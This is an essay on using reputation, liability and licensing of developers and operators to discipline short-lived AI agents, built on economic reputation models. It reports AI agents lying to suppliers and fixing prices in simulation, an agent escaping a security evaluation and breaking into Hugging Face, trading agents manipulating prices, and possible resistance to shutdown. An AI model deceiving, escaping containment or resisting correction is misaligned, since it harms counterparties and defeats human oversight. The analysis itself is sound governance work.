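# Disciplining short-sighted AI agents through their developers and operators: reputation, liability and licensing

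## Why a short-lived agent has little to lose, and how the stakes can move to the firm

An AI agent is a program, today usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks on its own by taking actions such as sending emails, placing orders, editing files and moving money. Companies increasingly let agents deal with outsiders, who need some reason to expect fair treatment. When outsiders deal with people and companies, reputation provides much of that reason. Whether it can do the same for AI agents depends on who stands to lose when an agent misbehaves.

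A café chain might set up a purchasing agent in the morning to buy paper cups and delete it that night. The agent can win a discount by falsely telling a supplier that a rival has offered a lower price. When the supplier finds out, the agent no longer exists, so the supplier can't blacklist or sue it. But the café chain still exists, and it must buy cups from the same supplier next month.

Agents do tell lies of this kind, at least in simulation. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), a model gets $500, a vending machine and one simulated year to make as much money as it can. In one run, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda but told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, a price its own supplier had refused. The new supplier matched the invented price. Andon Labs counted a false figure as a lie only if the model had the true one in front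 of it or its written reasoning showed that it had made the number up. By that test, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra never lied, while the cheaper GPT-6 Sol did. All these agents had months of trade ahead of them, so a short life cannot explain the lying, but it does remove the supplier's means of responding to a lie.

### Short-sighted and short-lived

An AI agent is myopic if it makes choices without regard to what happens after its task, session or identity ends. An agent can be myopic for two different reasons.

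One cause of an agent's short-sightedness is its training. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for good actions, and the agent ordinarily learns to maximise a sum of present and future rewards, *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ and so on. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much the future counts. The strictest form of myopic training sets γ to zero, so that only the immediate reward matters. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) discussed this as a possible safety measure, since an agent that gains nothing from later results has no incentive to carry out long-term plans. *MONA* (2025) kept the short-sighted optimisation but used a reward that expresses approval of an action in view of its likely later effects. The 2018 paper had already noted that myopic training makes the user responsible for avoiding bad long-term consequences.

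The horizon can also be longer than one step. *Scheming AIs* (2023) uses "incentivized episode" for the period within which an action's consequences affect how training adjusts the model. If training rewarded the cup-buying agent only for the day's result, next month's goodwill fell outside that period. What developers casually call an episode is only loosely related to it, so a developer cannot infer from a reset between sessions that the model learned to ignore what came after.

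An agent also has little to lose if it has no future. Even one that can plan years ahead may lose its name, memory and account tonight. Such an agent lacks what *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) calls "identity friction", the difficulty people ordinarily have in becoming someone else. A sanctioned agent can potentially clone itself and get new credentials, much as the owners of a "phoenix company" close a business to escape its liabilities and reopen under a new name.

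The right remedy depends on whether the agent cares about the future. A permanent name and a public rating might restrain a far-sighted agent that would otherwise disappear at the end of the day, but they would have no effect on one trained to give next month no weight.

### Why the usual threat fails

Suppose a supplier's goodwill is worth $300 a month to a buyer, in better prices and quicker delivery, and lying to the supplier would save the buyer $1,000 once. A buyer who expects two more years of trade would risk $7,200 (ignoring interest) to save $1,000, and so has good reason to stay honest. An agent that won't exist next month risks nothing by lying. Raising the value of goodwill to $3,000 a month doesn't help, because the agent still won't be there to benefit from it.

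*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) builds an economic model on this comparison and gives an exact condition for when honesty is the better choice. Reputation in the model is a stock of capital that attracts future business. It has a level (how good the ratings are) and a maturity (how much evidence lies behind them), since a high score from five jobs brings in less work than the same score from five thousand. At each point the agent either works honestly and keeps the stock, or cashes it in through a single act of cheating and starts again from a worse position. Cheating becomes attractive when restarting is easy and rebuilding is quick, and more so when no lasting, accountable principal (the party an agent acts for) stands behind the agent. The model also includes a complication missing from the soda example, which is that a better reputation brings in more business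 and so gives the agent more to steal.

Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026) go further in *Dissociative Identity* and argue that reputation cannot govern language-model agents. They describe reputation as a loop in which others observe a party's conduct, record it, and use the record to decide whether to trust that party with work, which rewards or punishes it. The loop needs what they call sanction sensitivity, meaning that a bad reputation must harm its holder and the harm must change what the holder does next. In their account, two features of language-model agents prevent this.

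An AI agent can be separated from its memory. A model's weights, the numbers set in training that govern its behaviour, stay fixed while the model is in use, so bad outcomes don't change them. What an agent learns during a conversation lasts only while that text stays in its working context, and an external memory is a database that the operator can wipe or edit. Hu and colleagues describe a thought experiment, a "virtual jail", in which someone writes into an agent's context that it has been punished for misconduct. The agent produces contrite language and promises to reform, but the lesson is lost when the context is cleared.

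Because agents are easy to copy, someone who deletes a misbehaving agent can restart the identical configuration within seconds, and deleting one copy doesn't affect the others. For these reasons, Hu and colleagues conclude that all four classic grounds for punishment (deterrence, retribution, incapacitation and rehabilitation) fail for such agents. They add that an operator can swap the model or its instructions without changing the agent's name.

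This argument is conceptual, and its conclusion about deterrence is too strong. An agent can be deterred without remembering a past punishment if it predicts a future cost and that prediction affects its choice. Some models respond this way when the task includes possible future rounds. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) reports tournaments of a repeated game in which each round might be the last. When the chance of termination rose from 10% to 25%, the rate at which Google's Gemini resumed cooperating after an opponent had exploited it fell from 3.4% to 1.7%. OpenAI's model became more forgiving over the same range. At 75%, Gemini defected unconditionally.

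So at least one model family behaved as if the future mattered to it. That does little to reassure the cup supplier, who faces an agent on its last day, the condition in which Gemini stopped cooperating. The stakes in those tournaments were also only points inside a single game. The narrower claim of Hu and colleagues still holds: in ordinary deployment, nothing that happens to tonight's agent reaches tomorrow's copy unless someone at a company carries it over by retraining the model, rewriting its instructions or saving its memory.

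### Good conduct without fear

Even so, a myopic agent need not cheat, because training can produce decent behaviour that does not depend on any threat. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 models play many games, including a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with a known end. In each round, the players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. In round ten nobody can retaliate, so a player who wants only points should defect.

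Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in that last round, whereas human players typically cooperate 10% to 20% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and then never in round ten, while OpenAI's small GPT-5 Nano hardly cooperated in any round. Affonso suggests that the Claude models may value cooperation in itself, but acknowledges that they may not be reasoning backwards from the end of the game. That second explanation is plausible, since *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found no last-round drop in a smaller model either, and attributes this to the model retrieving a stock strategy for the type of game instead of working out what the final round implies.

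The reason may not matter much to the supplier, but stability does. Affonso found that which company had trained a model explained more of the variation in cooperation than the model's size, reasoning ability or generation. Cooperation also changed between successive models, falling from 50.3% to 1.5% across small OpenAI models and rising from 8.3% to 56.8% across Google's. Newer models also vary between versions. Andon Labs reports that in the competitive version of the vending test, Claude Opus 5 fixed prices with its rivals, or tried to, in every one of its six games. Opus 5.5 weighed up the idea some thirty times and decided against it each time, though it still lied to suppliers.

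Developers have some influence over how their agents behave. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the character that Anthropic wants its models to have, and states that the document plays a crucial role in training and directly shapes behaviour. If good conduct comes from choices like these, it matters what gives a company reason to make them well and to keep doing so with each new model.

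### Who stands behind the agent

At least two companies are usually involved in building and running an agent. Anthropic divides Claude's "principals" into Anthropic itself, the operators who build on its programming interface, and the end users. In the café example, suppose the purchasing agent runs on Claude. Anthropic is the developer because it trained the model. The café chain is the operator because it configured the agent, gave it an email account and a spending limit, and put it to work. The branch manager who types "four hundred cups by Friday" is the user. The supplier is none of these. Where a point applies to both the developer and the operator, "firm" refers to both.

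The café chain and Anthropic have different stakes. The chain will deal with the cup supplier again, while Anthropic may never deal with that supplier but wants the chain, and thousands of businesses like it, to keep paying for Claude.

Sometimes one company is both developer and operator. In July 2026 an agent running on OpenAI's models escaped from an internal OpenAI security evaluation and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) recounts that Hugging Face later reconstructed roughly 17,600 actions over several days. No person directed each step, but people had told the system to pursue advanced exploitation, reduced its tendency to refuse, and relied on containment that failed. DeBardeleben calls the general pattern "accountability asymmetry", meaning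 that the people and institutions responsible for a system bear the consequences, while the component that selects the action bears none.

### The argument in five premises

One response would be to give agents a future to protect. DeBardeleben warns that such a system might resist shutdown or conceal its defects to keep its authority, which would be worse than the original problem. The alternative is to leave the agent as it is and threaten the firm with a loss. A firm that fears a loss spends more on care, meaning the training, testing, restricting and monitoring that prevent misconduct, and this changes what the agent does. The threat works only if five conditions hold.

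1. **The firm has something lasting to lose.** The café chain has reputational capital, the future profit it expects because others trust its name. A shell company that someone set up for a single deal has none.

2. **Others see the misconduct and trace it to the firm.** The supplier has to discover that the rival quote was false, and then connect a deleted agent with the café chain.

3. **The loss exceeds what the firm saves by carelessness.** The odds count as well as the size. If a lie costs the chain $20,000 but only one lie in ten comes to light, the expected loss per lie is $2,000, and a chain that looks only at money will not spend $5,000 to prevent it.

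4. **The firm can change what its agents do.** The café chain can require a person to approve every email, but it cannot retrain Claude. Anthropic can retrain Claude, but it did not write the chain's instructions.

5. **The firm expects to stay.** A chain that plans to close next week may have an excellent name today and still be in much the same position as its agent.

If one premise fails, the threat gives the firm little reason to take care, though its managers may do so anyway out of conscience or habit.

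Hu and colleagues accept that holding the operator accountable works for today's services, which have identifiable operators. But they expect it to fail as chains of delegation lengthen and the person at the end takes the blame for conduct he neither understood nor controlled, and to fail entirely for agents with no principal left. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, also think human accountability is insufficient and want the law to give incentives to the agents themselves. Yet Hu and colleagues also have to explain why reputation works for corporations, which have no bodies and feel nothing. They answer that shareholders lose wealth, executives face prosecution and employees lose jobs. The argument for moving the stakes to the firm requires only that such people exist and can influence the agent.

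DeBardeleben's more practical reservation is that liability may punish the company afterwards, but something still has to stop the agent when it is about to send the email. The threat of liability therefore has to influence the firm while it is deciding which permissions to grant and who reviews the agent's actions. If the company thinks about its reputation only after the supplier complains, it is too late to prevent the lie.

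### Lost business, damages and permission to operate

A firm can suffer three kinds of loss. Customers and trading partners can take their business elsewhere, and the profit the firm loses as a result is the reputational penalty. Courts can order the firm to pay damages. A government, or another body whose consent the firm needs, can withdraw permission to operate.

*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) points out that damaging a firm's reputation does not compensate the party it harmed. The cup supplier who turns down the café chain's next order has punished the chain but is still short of the money. Damages would repay him, provided that he can prove his case and the chain can pay. Conversely, a firm that settles quietly may pay in full without losing any customers.

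A firm that loses permission to sell a model can lose even satisfied customers. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. According to DeBardeleben, Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the restriction. The order concerned access to powerful capabilities rather than punishing an agent's misconduct, but it stopped Anthropic from selling either model for a short time.

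## The firm's name as a lasting asset

A company's employees, managers and owners can all change while customers go on trusting it. The café chain may replace its whole buying department within five years and still get good terms from the cup supplier, who deals with the chain and may not know any buyer by name. Economists studied this long before AI agents existed, because a human buyer who is about to retire also has little to gain from future goodwill. Their explanation is that whoever owns the name loses money when others stop trusting it.

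### A name that outlives its owners

Kreps (1990), in *Corporate Culture and Economic Theory*, gave an influential version of this explanation. It starts from a simple game in which a buyer decides whether to trust a seller. In edegan.com's summary of the chapter, *Kreps (1990)* (2016), both get a payoff of 0 if she refuses. If she trusts him, he can honour her trust, which gives each of them 1, or abuse it, which gives him 2 and her −1.

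If they meet only once, the seller will abuse the buyer's trust, because doing so yields 2 instead of 1. The buyer can work this out, so she refuses, and both get 0 when each could have had 1.

Honesty can become the seller's better choice if he and the buyer expect to meet repeatedly. The buyer can trust the seller until he first abuses her trust, and never afterwards. An honest seller then gets 1 each period, which is worth 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ) today, where δ is the discount factor, the value today of a dollar due next period. A seller who cheats gets 2 once and nothing more. He does at least as well by staying honest if 1/(1 − δ) is at least 2, that is, if δ is at least one half.

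Kreps then supposes that each seller lives for one period only. A threat to stop trading with him next period is useless, as it is against the café chain's purchasing agent. But the sellers can trade a name:

1. At the start of the period, the seller buys the name from its previous owner at a price *p*.
2. Buyers trust a seller whose name has no record of abuse and refuse everyone else.
3. The seller honours or abuses the trust he gets.
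4. If he honoured it, he sells the name to the next seller for *p*. If he abused it, nobody will pay anything for the name.

An honest seller pays *p* for the name, earns 1 and gets *p* back, so he ends up with 1. A cheat pays *p*, earns 2 and gets nothing back, so he ends up with 2 − *p*. Honesty is more profitable whenever *p* is more than 1. If the name costs 5, for example, the honest seller makes 1 and the cheat loses 3.

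This ignores the wait between buying the name and selling it. If the seller values the later payment at δ*p*, he stays honest as long as 1 + δ*p* is at least 2, so the price must be at least 1/δ. He will buy the name only if 1 + δ*p* is at least the price, so the price can't be more than 1/(1 − δ). At δ = 0.9, any price between about 1.11 and 10 works. Both limits can be met only if δ is at least one half, which is the same patience the long-lived seller needed. A name that can be sold is therefore a full substitute for a long life, provided its owner wants the money from the sale.

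This is why an owner behaves well even in his last week. The name will outlast his career, and the price he gets for it depends on how he has used it. An owner can also sell the name indirectly. When a shareholder in the café chain sells her shares, the price includes the chain's reputational capital.

The argument works only if each owner can expect to sell the name to another. Suppose everyone knew that the name would become worthless on a certain date. The last owner could not sell it, so he would cheat, and customers, expecting this, would not trust him. He would therefore pay nothing for the name, so the owner before him would also have nothing to protect, and so on back to the first. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, describe the same unravelling for a firm with a known closing date. They add that it happens only if customers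 know the date in advance. If customers know only that every firm closes some day, trust can survive, though a few of them will buy from a firm in its last period and be cheated.

The edegan.com summary also lists some weaknesses in Kreps's model. Buyers trust a clean name only because they expect its owner to protect it, and he protects it only because he expects later buyers to trust it. Universal distrust would be just as stable, so a new AI company can't count on trust merely because everybody would gain from it. In the model, a name is also worth no more after a hundred honest periods than after one. The model doesn't determine the price or consider whether customers notice that a name has changed hands, although a name sold in secret could end up with someone who plans to abuse it.

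Kreps also considered how people decide whether a firm has abused their trust. Itoh (2016), in *A Retrospective*, explains that Kreps had in mind employers and employees, who can't write a contract covering everything that might happen. The employee lets the employer decide what to do when something isn't covered, relying on the employer's wish to keep a reputation for fairness. But the two may later disagree about what would have been fair. Kreps's "corporate culture" is largely a set of principles that lets both sides judge this. An operator might adopt a rule that its purchasing agents never mention a quote they can't produce, which would give the cup supplier a clear test. *Claude's Constitution* might do something similar for a developer, since outsiders can compare Claude's behaviour with it.

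Members of an organisation can also keep each other honest without buying or selling anything, as long as they don't all leave at once. Jacques Crémer made this argument in *Cooperation in Ongoing Organizations* (1986). Suppose, for example, that three people share a firm's output equally. Each stays for three years, and every year one retires and another joins. If one of them works hard for a year, output rises by 3 and his own share by 1, but the effort is as bad for him as losing 2, so nobody would work hard if only that year mattered.

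They might, however, have an understanding that the two younger members work hard, the oldest does not, and everyone stops if a younger member slacks. While this holds, output is 6 and each gets 2, so the younger two break even and the oldest gets 2 without working. A member who slacks in his second year nets 1 that year and nothing the next, whereas one who works nets nothing that year and 2 the next, so he works. If all three retired on the same day, nobody would work in the final year, and so nobody would work in the earlier years either.

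*Ownership structure, organizational reform and corporate reputations* (Noe, Rebello and Rietz, 2014) groups Crémer's model with others in which a team as a whole gains a reputation and makes the sacrifices it requires. AI agents can overlap as team members do, since an operator may run dozens at once and replace them one by one. But an agent never gets the easy final year that makes a team member's earlier effort worthwhile.

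### A price worth protecting

A name is worth protecting only if its owner makes a profit from it. In Klein and Leffler's model, customers can't judge quality before they buy and no court enforces promises, but every customer immediately hears about any cheating and never buys from the cheat again. Firms will still cheat if competition has driven the price down to the cost of honest production, because they then make no profit on future sales and lose nothing when those sales stop.

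Suppose a company rents out AI bookkeeping agents and promises that a person checks their work. Providing the service costs the company $1,000 per customer a year with the checks and $600 without. At a price of $1,000, an honest company makes no profit, while a company that secretly drops the checks makes $400 per customer before its customers leave. At a price of $1,050, the honest company makes $50 per customer every year, and with δ = 0.9 the profits from next year onwards are worth $450 today. Dropping the checks would save it $400 this year but lose it that $450, so it keeps its promise.

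Klein and Leffler call the extra $50 a price premium. They compare it to "protection money" that customers pay to be treated honestly. A firm that cheats forfeits the rest of the premium, so the premium works like a bond, a sum that someone hands over in advance and loses by breaking a promise. The required premium is smaller if customers buy often, if they can detect the worst quality before buying, or if the firm expects its sales to grow. A growing AI company therefore has more to lose than its present profits suggest.

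A premium also attracts rivals. They can't win customers by charging less, because customers take a lower price as a sign that the seller will cheat. Instead, firms compete by spending on signs, logos and advertising, until they make only a normal return on what they have spent. This spending still works as a bond that the firm would lose if it cheated, because a sign with the firm's name on it is useless to anyone else. Klein and Leffler therefore treat heavy advertising as evidence that a firm has something to lose.

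An asset gives a firm a reason to behave well to the extent that the firm can't recover the asset's value if customers leave. A developer's data centre is therefore weaker security than its cost suggests, since a developer that nobody trusted could rent the computers to someone else. The developer's name and customer relationships are harder to sell separately.

A cheating firm can also increase its sales, in which case a higher premium raises both what it gains from cheating and what it stands to lose. Klein and Leffler calculate that at an interest rate of 5%, a high enough premium will still keep a firm honest unless cheating would let it expand its output by more than about twenty times. Few factories could expand that much. A company that can copy a software agent almost for free comes closer, though it still has to find customers and pay for computing.

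### When care pays

In Klein and Leffler's model, customers always find out when a firm lapses. Suppose instead that they might not. A trusted firm earns R each year before paying for care, which costs *c*. If it takes no care, there is a chance *q* that others detect the lapse, trace it to the firm and stop trusting it altogether. For example, if careless agents cause trouble in half of all years, and people trace one such case in five to the firm, *q* is 0.10. The discount factor δ now allows both for interest and for the chance that the firm will have closed by next year.

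A firm that always takes care makes R − *c* this year and then faces the same prospects again. Its value V is therefore R − *c* + δV, which gives

V = (R − *c*) / (1 − δ).

If the firm skips care for one year, it saves *c* and has a chance *q* of losing everything from next year onwards, which is worth δV today. So care pays if

*c* ≤ *q* × δ × V.

Suppose the bookkeeping company earns R = 16 and spends *c* = 6, both in thousands of dollars a year, and δ = 0.9. Its value is (16 − 6) / (1 − 0.9) = 100. If people detect one lapse in ten, the expected loss from carelessness is 0.10 × 0.9 × 100 = 9, which is more than the 6 that care costs, so care pays. If they detect only one lapse in twenty, the expected loss is 4.5 and care does not pay. Care breaks even at a detection rate of one in fifteen.

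The answer is the same if we compare a firm that always takes care with one that never does. The careless firm would be worth about 84 at *q* = 0.10, less than the careful firm's 100, but about 110 at *q* = 0.05.

A myopic agent has δ = 0, so the right-hand side of the condition is zero. Care that costs anything is therefore never worthwhile, whatever *q* and V are.

The condition combines the five premises of the argument. V measures what the firm has to lose, *q* reflects whether others see misconduct and trace it to the firm, and δ partly reflects whether the firm expects to stay. The inequality compares the loss with the saving. The fifth premise, that a firm can change what its agents do, is built in as the assumption that spending *c* prevents the lapse.

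Concern for its reputation will also lead a company to spend only so much on care, since every dollar spent on care reduces the profit that makes the name valuable. With one lapse in ten detected, the bookkeeping company would be willing to spend at most about 7.6 a year. A higher price would help, but it might have to be much higher. In the earlier example, a premium of about $44 per customer was enough to keep the company honest when customers always found out about lapses. If they found out about only one in ten, the premium would have to be about $444, on top of a service that costs $1,000, and customers might well prefer a cheaper service that they don't trust.

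### The agent owns no share of the name

Kreps's one-period sellers behave well because they get the resale price. If the café chain's owner sells the business, the AI purchasing agent that kept its suppliers happy gets none of the price, and a share would not motivate an agent trained to ignore next month. Kreps's argument therefore applies to the firm's owner, and the incentive reaches the agent only if the firm passes it on.

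A firm can use pay to give its human managers a stake in protecting its name. Noe and colleagues study a firm whose hired manager can secretly use a cheap and risky method of production. In their model, the best contract makes a single payment that depends on whether the firm still has revenue, usually near the end of the manager's time there. They compare it to an executive retirement plan. A pension can't motivate a myopic AI agent, so its firm has to spend the money on precautions instead.

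The laboratory experiment *Sustaining Group Reputation* examines two ways of protecting a shared name that are available to groups but not to individuals: sharing information within the group and punishing members. Punishing an agent that no longer exists is pointless, but information about what it did is still useful. The café chain can record which agent lied to the supplier and change the configuration it uses to create the next one.

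Many firms already rely on controls in this way. Noe and colleagues point out that a large company's reputation often belongs to the institutions that control its employees and has little to do with the employees' own reputations. Customers have never heard of these "reputationless" agents. Their example is Lululemon, a Canadian maker of sports clothing. In 2013, customers found that its yoga trousers became see-through when stretched, because factory-level managers had bought substandard fabric.

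Lululemon's revenue and share price fell sharply. Its board announced a new system of factory oversight and organisational structure, but its press release did not mention the factory managers or the chief executive's departure. Customers had no opinion of the factory managers, old or new, but wanted to know whether the company would catch bad fabric next time. Similarly, the cup supplier needs to know whether the café chain has stopped its agents from inventing quotes, whichever agent writes to him next month.

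Lululemon's case also helps answer the objection that a corporation has no body to punish, since Noe and colleagues report that its investors bore most of the loss. Much like Kreps's sellers, investors own something that loses value when customers stop trusting the name. They can also respond through the board, which can change the controls or replace the managers.

But the people who lose the money may not be those who decided to spend less on care, and owners often can't see what managers do. A manager on a fixed salary who will soon leave is rather like a seller who trades for only one period and has no firm name to sell. The objection is wrong that nobody suffers, but the problem it raises is real if those who suffer have no influence over the agents.

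Lululemon's reforms raise a further difficulty, because the chance to repair a damaged name can make a firm less careful beforehand. In Noe and colleagues' model, it has this effect when the owner runs the firm himself, but it can have the opposite effect when he hires a manager. An owner might take less care because the expected loss is smaller. If the bookkeeping company could recover half the value of its name at no cost, its expected loss at *q* = 0.10 would fall from 9 to 4.5, and care costing 6 would no longer be worthwhile.

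### How reputations fade, and what renews them

So far we have assumed that one detected lapse destroys the firm's name, but real customers are often unsure what they have seen. A wrong entry in the accounts may mean that the bookkeeping company has stopped checking, or it may be an error that even a careful checker could miss. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2004) proves that under such uncertainty a firm cannot permanently maintain a reputation for conduct that goes against its own interests.

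Customers think the firm may be either a committed type, which always takes care whatever the cost, or a normal type, which takes care only when that is profitable. A normal firm may imitate a committed one to win trust. Customers never see whether the firm took care, only the results, which are good more often when it did.

Customers can't keep expecting a normal firm to take care every time. If they did, a bad result wouldn't help them distinguish it from a committed firm, so it wouldn't reduce their trust. A normal firm could then skip care without any penalty, and it would. A normal firm must therefore sometimes lapse, which makes its results slightly different from a committed firm's, and with enough results customers will learn which type they are dealing with.

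Each lapse does less harm to a firm with a strong reputation. Suppose a bad year happens 10% of the time when a firm takes care and 30% of the time when it doesn't. Customers who are 50% sure that a firm is committed to taking care will be only 25% sure after one bad year, while customers who are 99% sure will still be 97% sure. The firm with the better name may therefore face a lower *q* in the earlier condition. Cripps and colleagues find that the harm to the firm from a single small lapse eventually falls almost to zero, but that repeated lapses reveal that the firm isn't committed. If customers could see every choice, one lapse would expose the firm, so it would have a reason to avoid lapses and its reputation could last.

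The theorem implies that, in the very long run, customers stop believing the firm would take care even if doing so were unprofitable. It does not predict that every firm ends up careless. Mailath and Samuelson (2013), in *Reputations in Repeated Games*, note that a sufficiently patient firm can still do very well out of its reputation in the meantime. They also describe a case in which customers know that the firm is the normal type, and it takes care anyway because any bad result leads to several periods of low prices. This case is closer to Kreps's argument, which does not require the seller to have a good character.

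Mailath and Samuelson's survey covers several ways a reputation can be renewed. One is for customers to have short memories or short records, so that they never collect enough evidence to be sure about the firm. This lets the reputation last but does little to protect customers, because in the simplest version the firm repeatedly builds up trust and then exploits it.

Ratings can do better, and in one model their effect can last indefinitely. In that model, an agency sees all the results but shows customers only a current grade. The firm loses business for a while after a low grade, which gives it a reason to take care, and customers never see enough of the record to work out the firm's type. The effect depends on the agency getting informative results.

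A reputation can also last if the firm might change owners without customers noticing. Suppose there is always some chance that an incompetent owner has replaced a competent one. Customers can never be certain of the firm, so each new result affects their opinion, and the competent owner has to keep proving himself. Mailath and Samuelson show that he can then have reason to take care in every period, as long as care is cheap enough. Customers' doubt can therefore be good for the firm, because without such replacements they may become so sure of the owner that he no longer has a reason to try.

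Customers of AI companies have plenty of reason to worry, since a new model may behave quite differently from the last one under the same name. Hu and colleagues treated such changes as a reason reputation fails, and replacing the model does make the old record a worse guide to the new agent. But these changes may also keep customers from becoming complacent, and so give the developer a reason to take care with each release.

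Concern for reputation can also make behaviour worse. Mailath and Samuelson discuss an expert, such as a doctor, who must sometimes recommend drastic treatment. Bad doctors always recommend it, so a good doctor who is worried about looking like a bad one may avoid it even when the patient needs it. Patients foresee this and stay away, although he would have treated them properly if he had not cared about his reputation. An operator might similarly make its agents refuse legitimate requests that look alarming.

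A firm's incentive to invest in quality also depends on whether customers learn from successes or from failures. In another model in the survey, customers learn about a firm's quality only through occasional breakdowns. A firm with a good name may then keep investing to avoid a breakdown, while one whose reputation has fallen too far stops investing, because customers expect no investment from it and nothing it does will change their minds. News about the honesty of AI agents also tends to come from failures, since a broken promise attracts more attention than a kept one. If so, a developer that has lost its good name will have less reason to train its next agents well than one that still has it.

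## Whether misconduct is seen and traced to the firm

In the condition for when care pays, *c* ≤ *q* × δ × V, the number *q* stood for the chance that others detect a lapse and trace it to the firm. For that to happen, three things have to go right:

1. **Someone notices the harm.** The cup supplier discovers that the rival quote never existed.
2. **Someone links the harm to an agent.** He establishes that an AI purchasing agent wrote the email.
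3. **Someone links the agent to a firm.** He finds out that the agent worked for the café chain.

Suppose people notice half of all cases of misconduct, link half of those cases to an agent, and trace 40% of the linked cases to a firm. The chance that a case is traced to a firm is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.10.

If each careless year produces one such case, this is the *q* of 0.10 at which care was worth its cost to the bookkeeping company. If the chance of linking the agent to the firm falls from 40% to 20%, *q* halves to 0.05 and care is no longer worth its cost, even though people notice just as much harm as before. If nobody can ever tell whose agent it was, the threat disappears.

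A firm is easier to catch if its agents misbehave often. If each case has a 10% chance of being traced to the firm, the chance that at least one of ten independent cases is traced is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. But the cases may not be independent. If a firm's agents all work through accounts that hide who runs them, the same obstacle makes every case hard to trace, and further cases add less to the chance of catching the firm.

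Hu and colleagues cite a similar threshold from evolutionary biology. People will help strangers in the hope that others later reward them only if *q* > *c*/*b*, where *q* is the chance of knowing someone's reputation, *c* the cost of helping and *b* the benefit. The firm's condition has the same form, *q* ≥ *c*/(δV).

Whether harm is harder to notice or to trace depends on who suffers it. Customers know which firm they paid, so their difficulty is usually noticing the harm. The bookkeeping company's clients may not find a false entry for years, but when they do, they will know whom to blame. A third party may notice harm at once but have no idea who is responsible. Some harm to third parties is also hard to notice. *How to Count AIs* cites research in which AI trading agents learned, without anyone asking them to, to push up a share price and then sell. An investor who bought at the top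 would know only that he had lost money.

### Thin identity

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib call the link between an AI agent's acts and a human principal "thin identity". They illustrate the problem of tracing this link with a story set in 2030. A householder's Claude app offers to speed up his internet connection, and he taps "Yes". Claude starts seventeen copies of itself and consults a service built on a GPT model, while cheap open-source Qwen agents examine his router and the networks nearby. His Alexa coordinates the work and announces twenty minutes later that the connection can be 60% better. He declines to read the technical details.

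Three months later, two FBI agents tell him that his home network has been using other people's networks, including a defence contractor's, which is a federal crime. He asks Claude to investigate. The Qwen agents had consulted MeshBoost, a crowd-sourced mapping service, and something calling itself "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" had approved the connection. MeshBoost claims that its agents only pass on what users provide. Alexa, Claude and GPT all say they kept to his settings. The Qwen agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the system that approved the connection.

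The name in the log doesn't establish who was responsible. Anthropic probably did not tell its model to break into networks, and a user is a likelier culprit, but the log doesn't identify the user. Arbel and colleagues also consider a version in which one person tricks a GPT model into building the whole scheme, which then traps an innocent Claude. A court can't decide whether anyone was careless until somebody establishes whose agent did what.

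Better record-keeping would help, but the householder, the developers and MeshBoost all know that they risk liability simply by making or using agents. Other things being equal, each would therefore prefer that their agents' acts not be traced to them, even if they mean no harm. Business owners have long hidden behind chains of subsidiaries, and copies of an agent could serve the same purpose while being far easier to start than a company.

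The way developers release a model can also make them harder to trace. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, considers a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights, which would let anyone run it. If a criminal uses the published model in a cyberattack, the victims will often struggle to prove which model he used. If the developer had kept the weights and sold access instead, its logs might have provided that proof. Publishing the weights can therefore be legally safer for the developer even though it leaves more room for misuse, but a court might hold that the decision to publish was itself negligent.

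A firm that wants to charge a premium for its good reputation has to be recognisable to its customers, but it gains little from being recognisable to strangers whom its agents harm. Voluntary identification is therefore likely to cover ordinary sales much better than break-ins.

### Identifiers and registries

A car's number plate lets the authorities find its owner. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, propose something similar for AI agents. "Identity binding" verifies the identity of a person or company and links it to an agent or its acts. "Certification" attaches verifiable claims to the agent, such as which tools it can use or whether a person reviews its actions. An "agent ID" is a unique identifier for one running copy of an agent, and it can carry both the certificates and the bound identity. If an agent splits a harmful task among sub-agents, IDs could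 link them all to the agent that created them.

Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could keep the principal's name private and release it when necessary, much as internet providers share customers' details in criminal investigations.

Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a more specific design from an August 2026 workshop. Each agent would register with an independent registry and receive a pseudonym tied to a legally responsible person or company. Depending on how much money was at stake, the cup supplier could ignore the pseudonym, confirm that it exists, or ask the registry about the agent's authority to place orders. If the agent did harm, the registry could reveal the responsible person or company through a legal process. Because people can copy, split and merge agents, the registry would also have to track which agents came from which.

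No such system was in general use by late August 2026. Hadfield and colleagues write that work on protocols and standards is at an early stage and that the infrastructure to identify and track today's agents is still missing. They add that existing standards can already support verifiable claims about an agent and lasting records of what it did. Hu and colleagues list several registries and reputation schemes, including NANDA and ERC-8004, but describe them as recent proposals.

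Most services still rely on ordinary logins. Banks check their customers' identities and many websites require an account, so an agent's acts there can be traced to the account holder, though sometimes only to a pseudonym. A login for one service also can't show that the same agent has been active on another. Chan and colleagues found no comparable system for dealings between agents.

A login can also identify the wrong person. In the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents used login credentials that belonged to Hugging Face users and were publicly exposed on the internet, so the accounts pointed to people who had nothing to do with the attack. Thieves can steal agent IDs too. A business can refuse to deal with an agent that has no ID, just as a bank can refuse to open an account for someone without a passport, but refusing does not stop agents that break in, as they did at Hugging Face.

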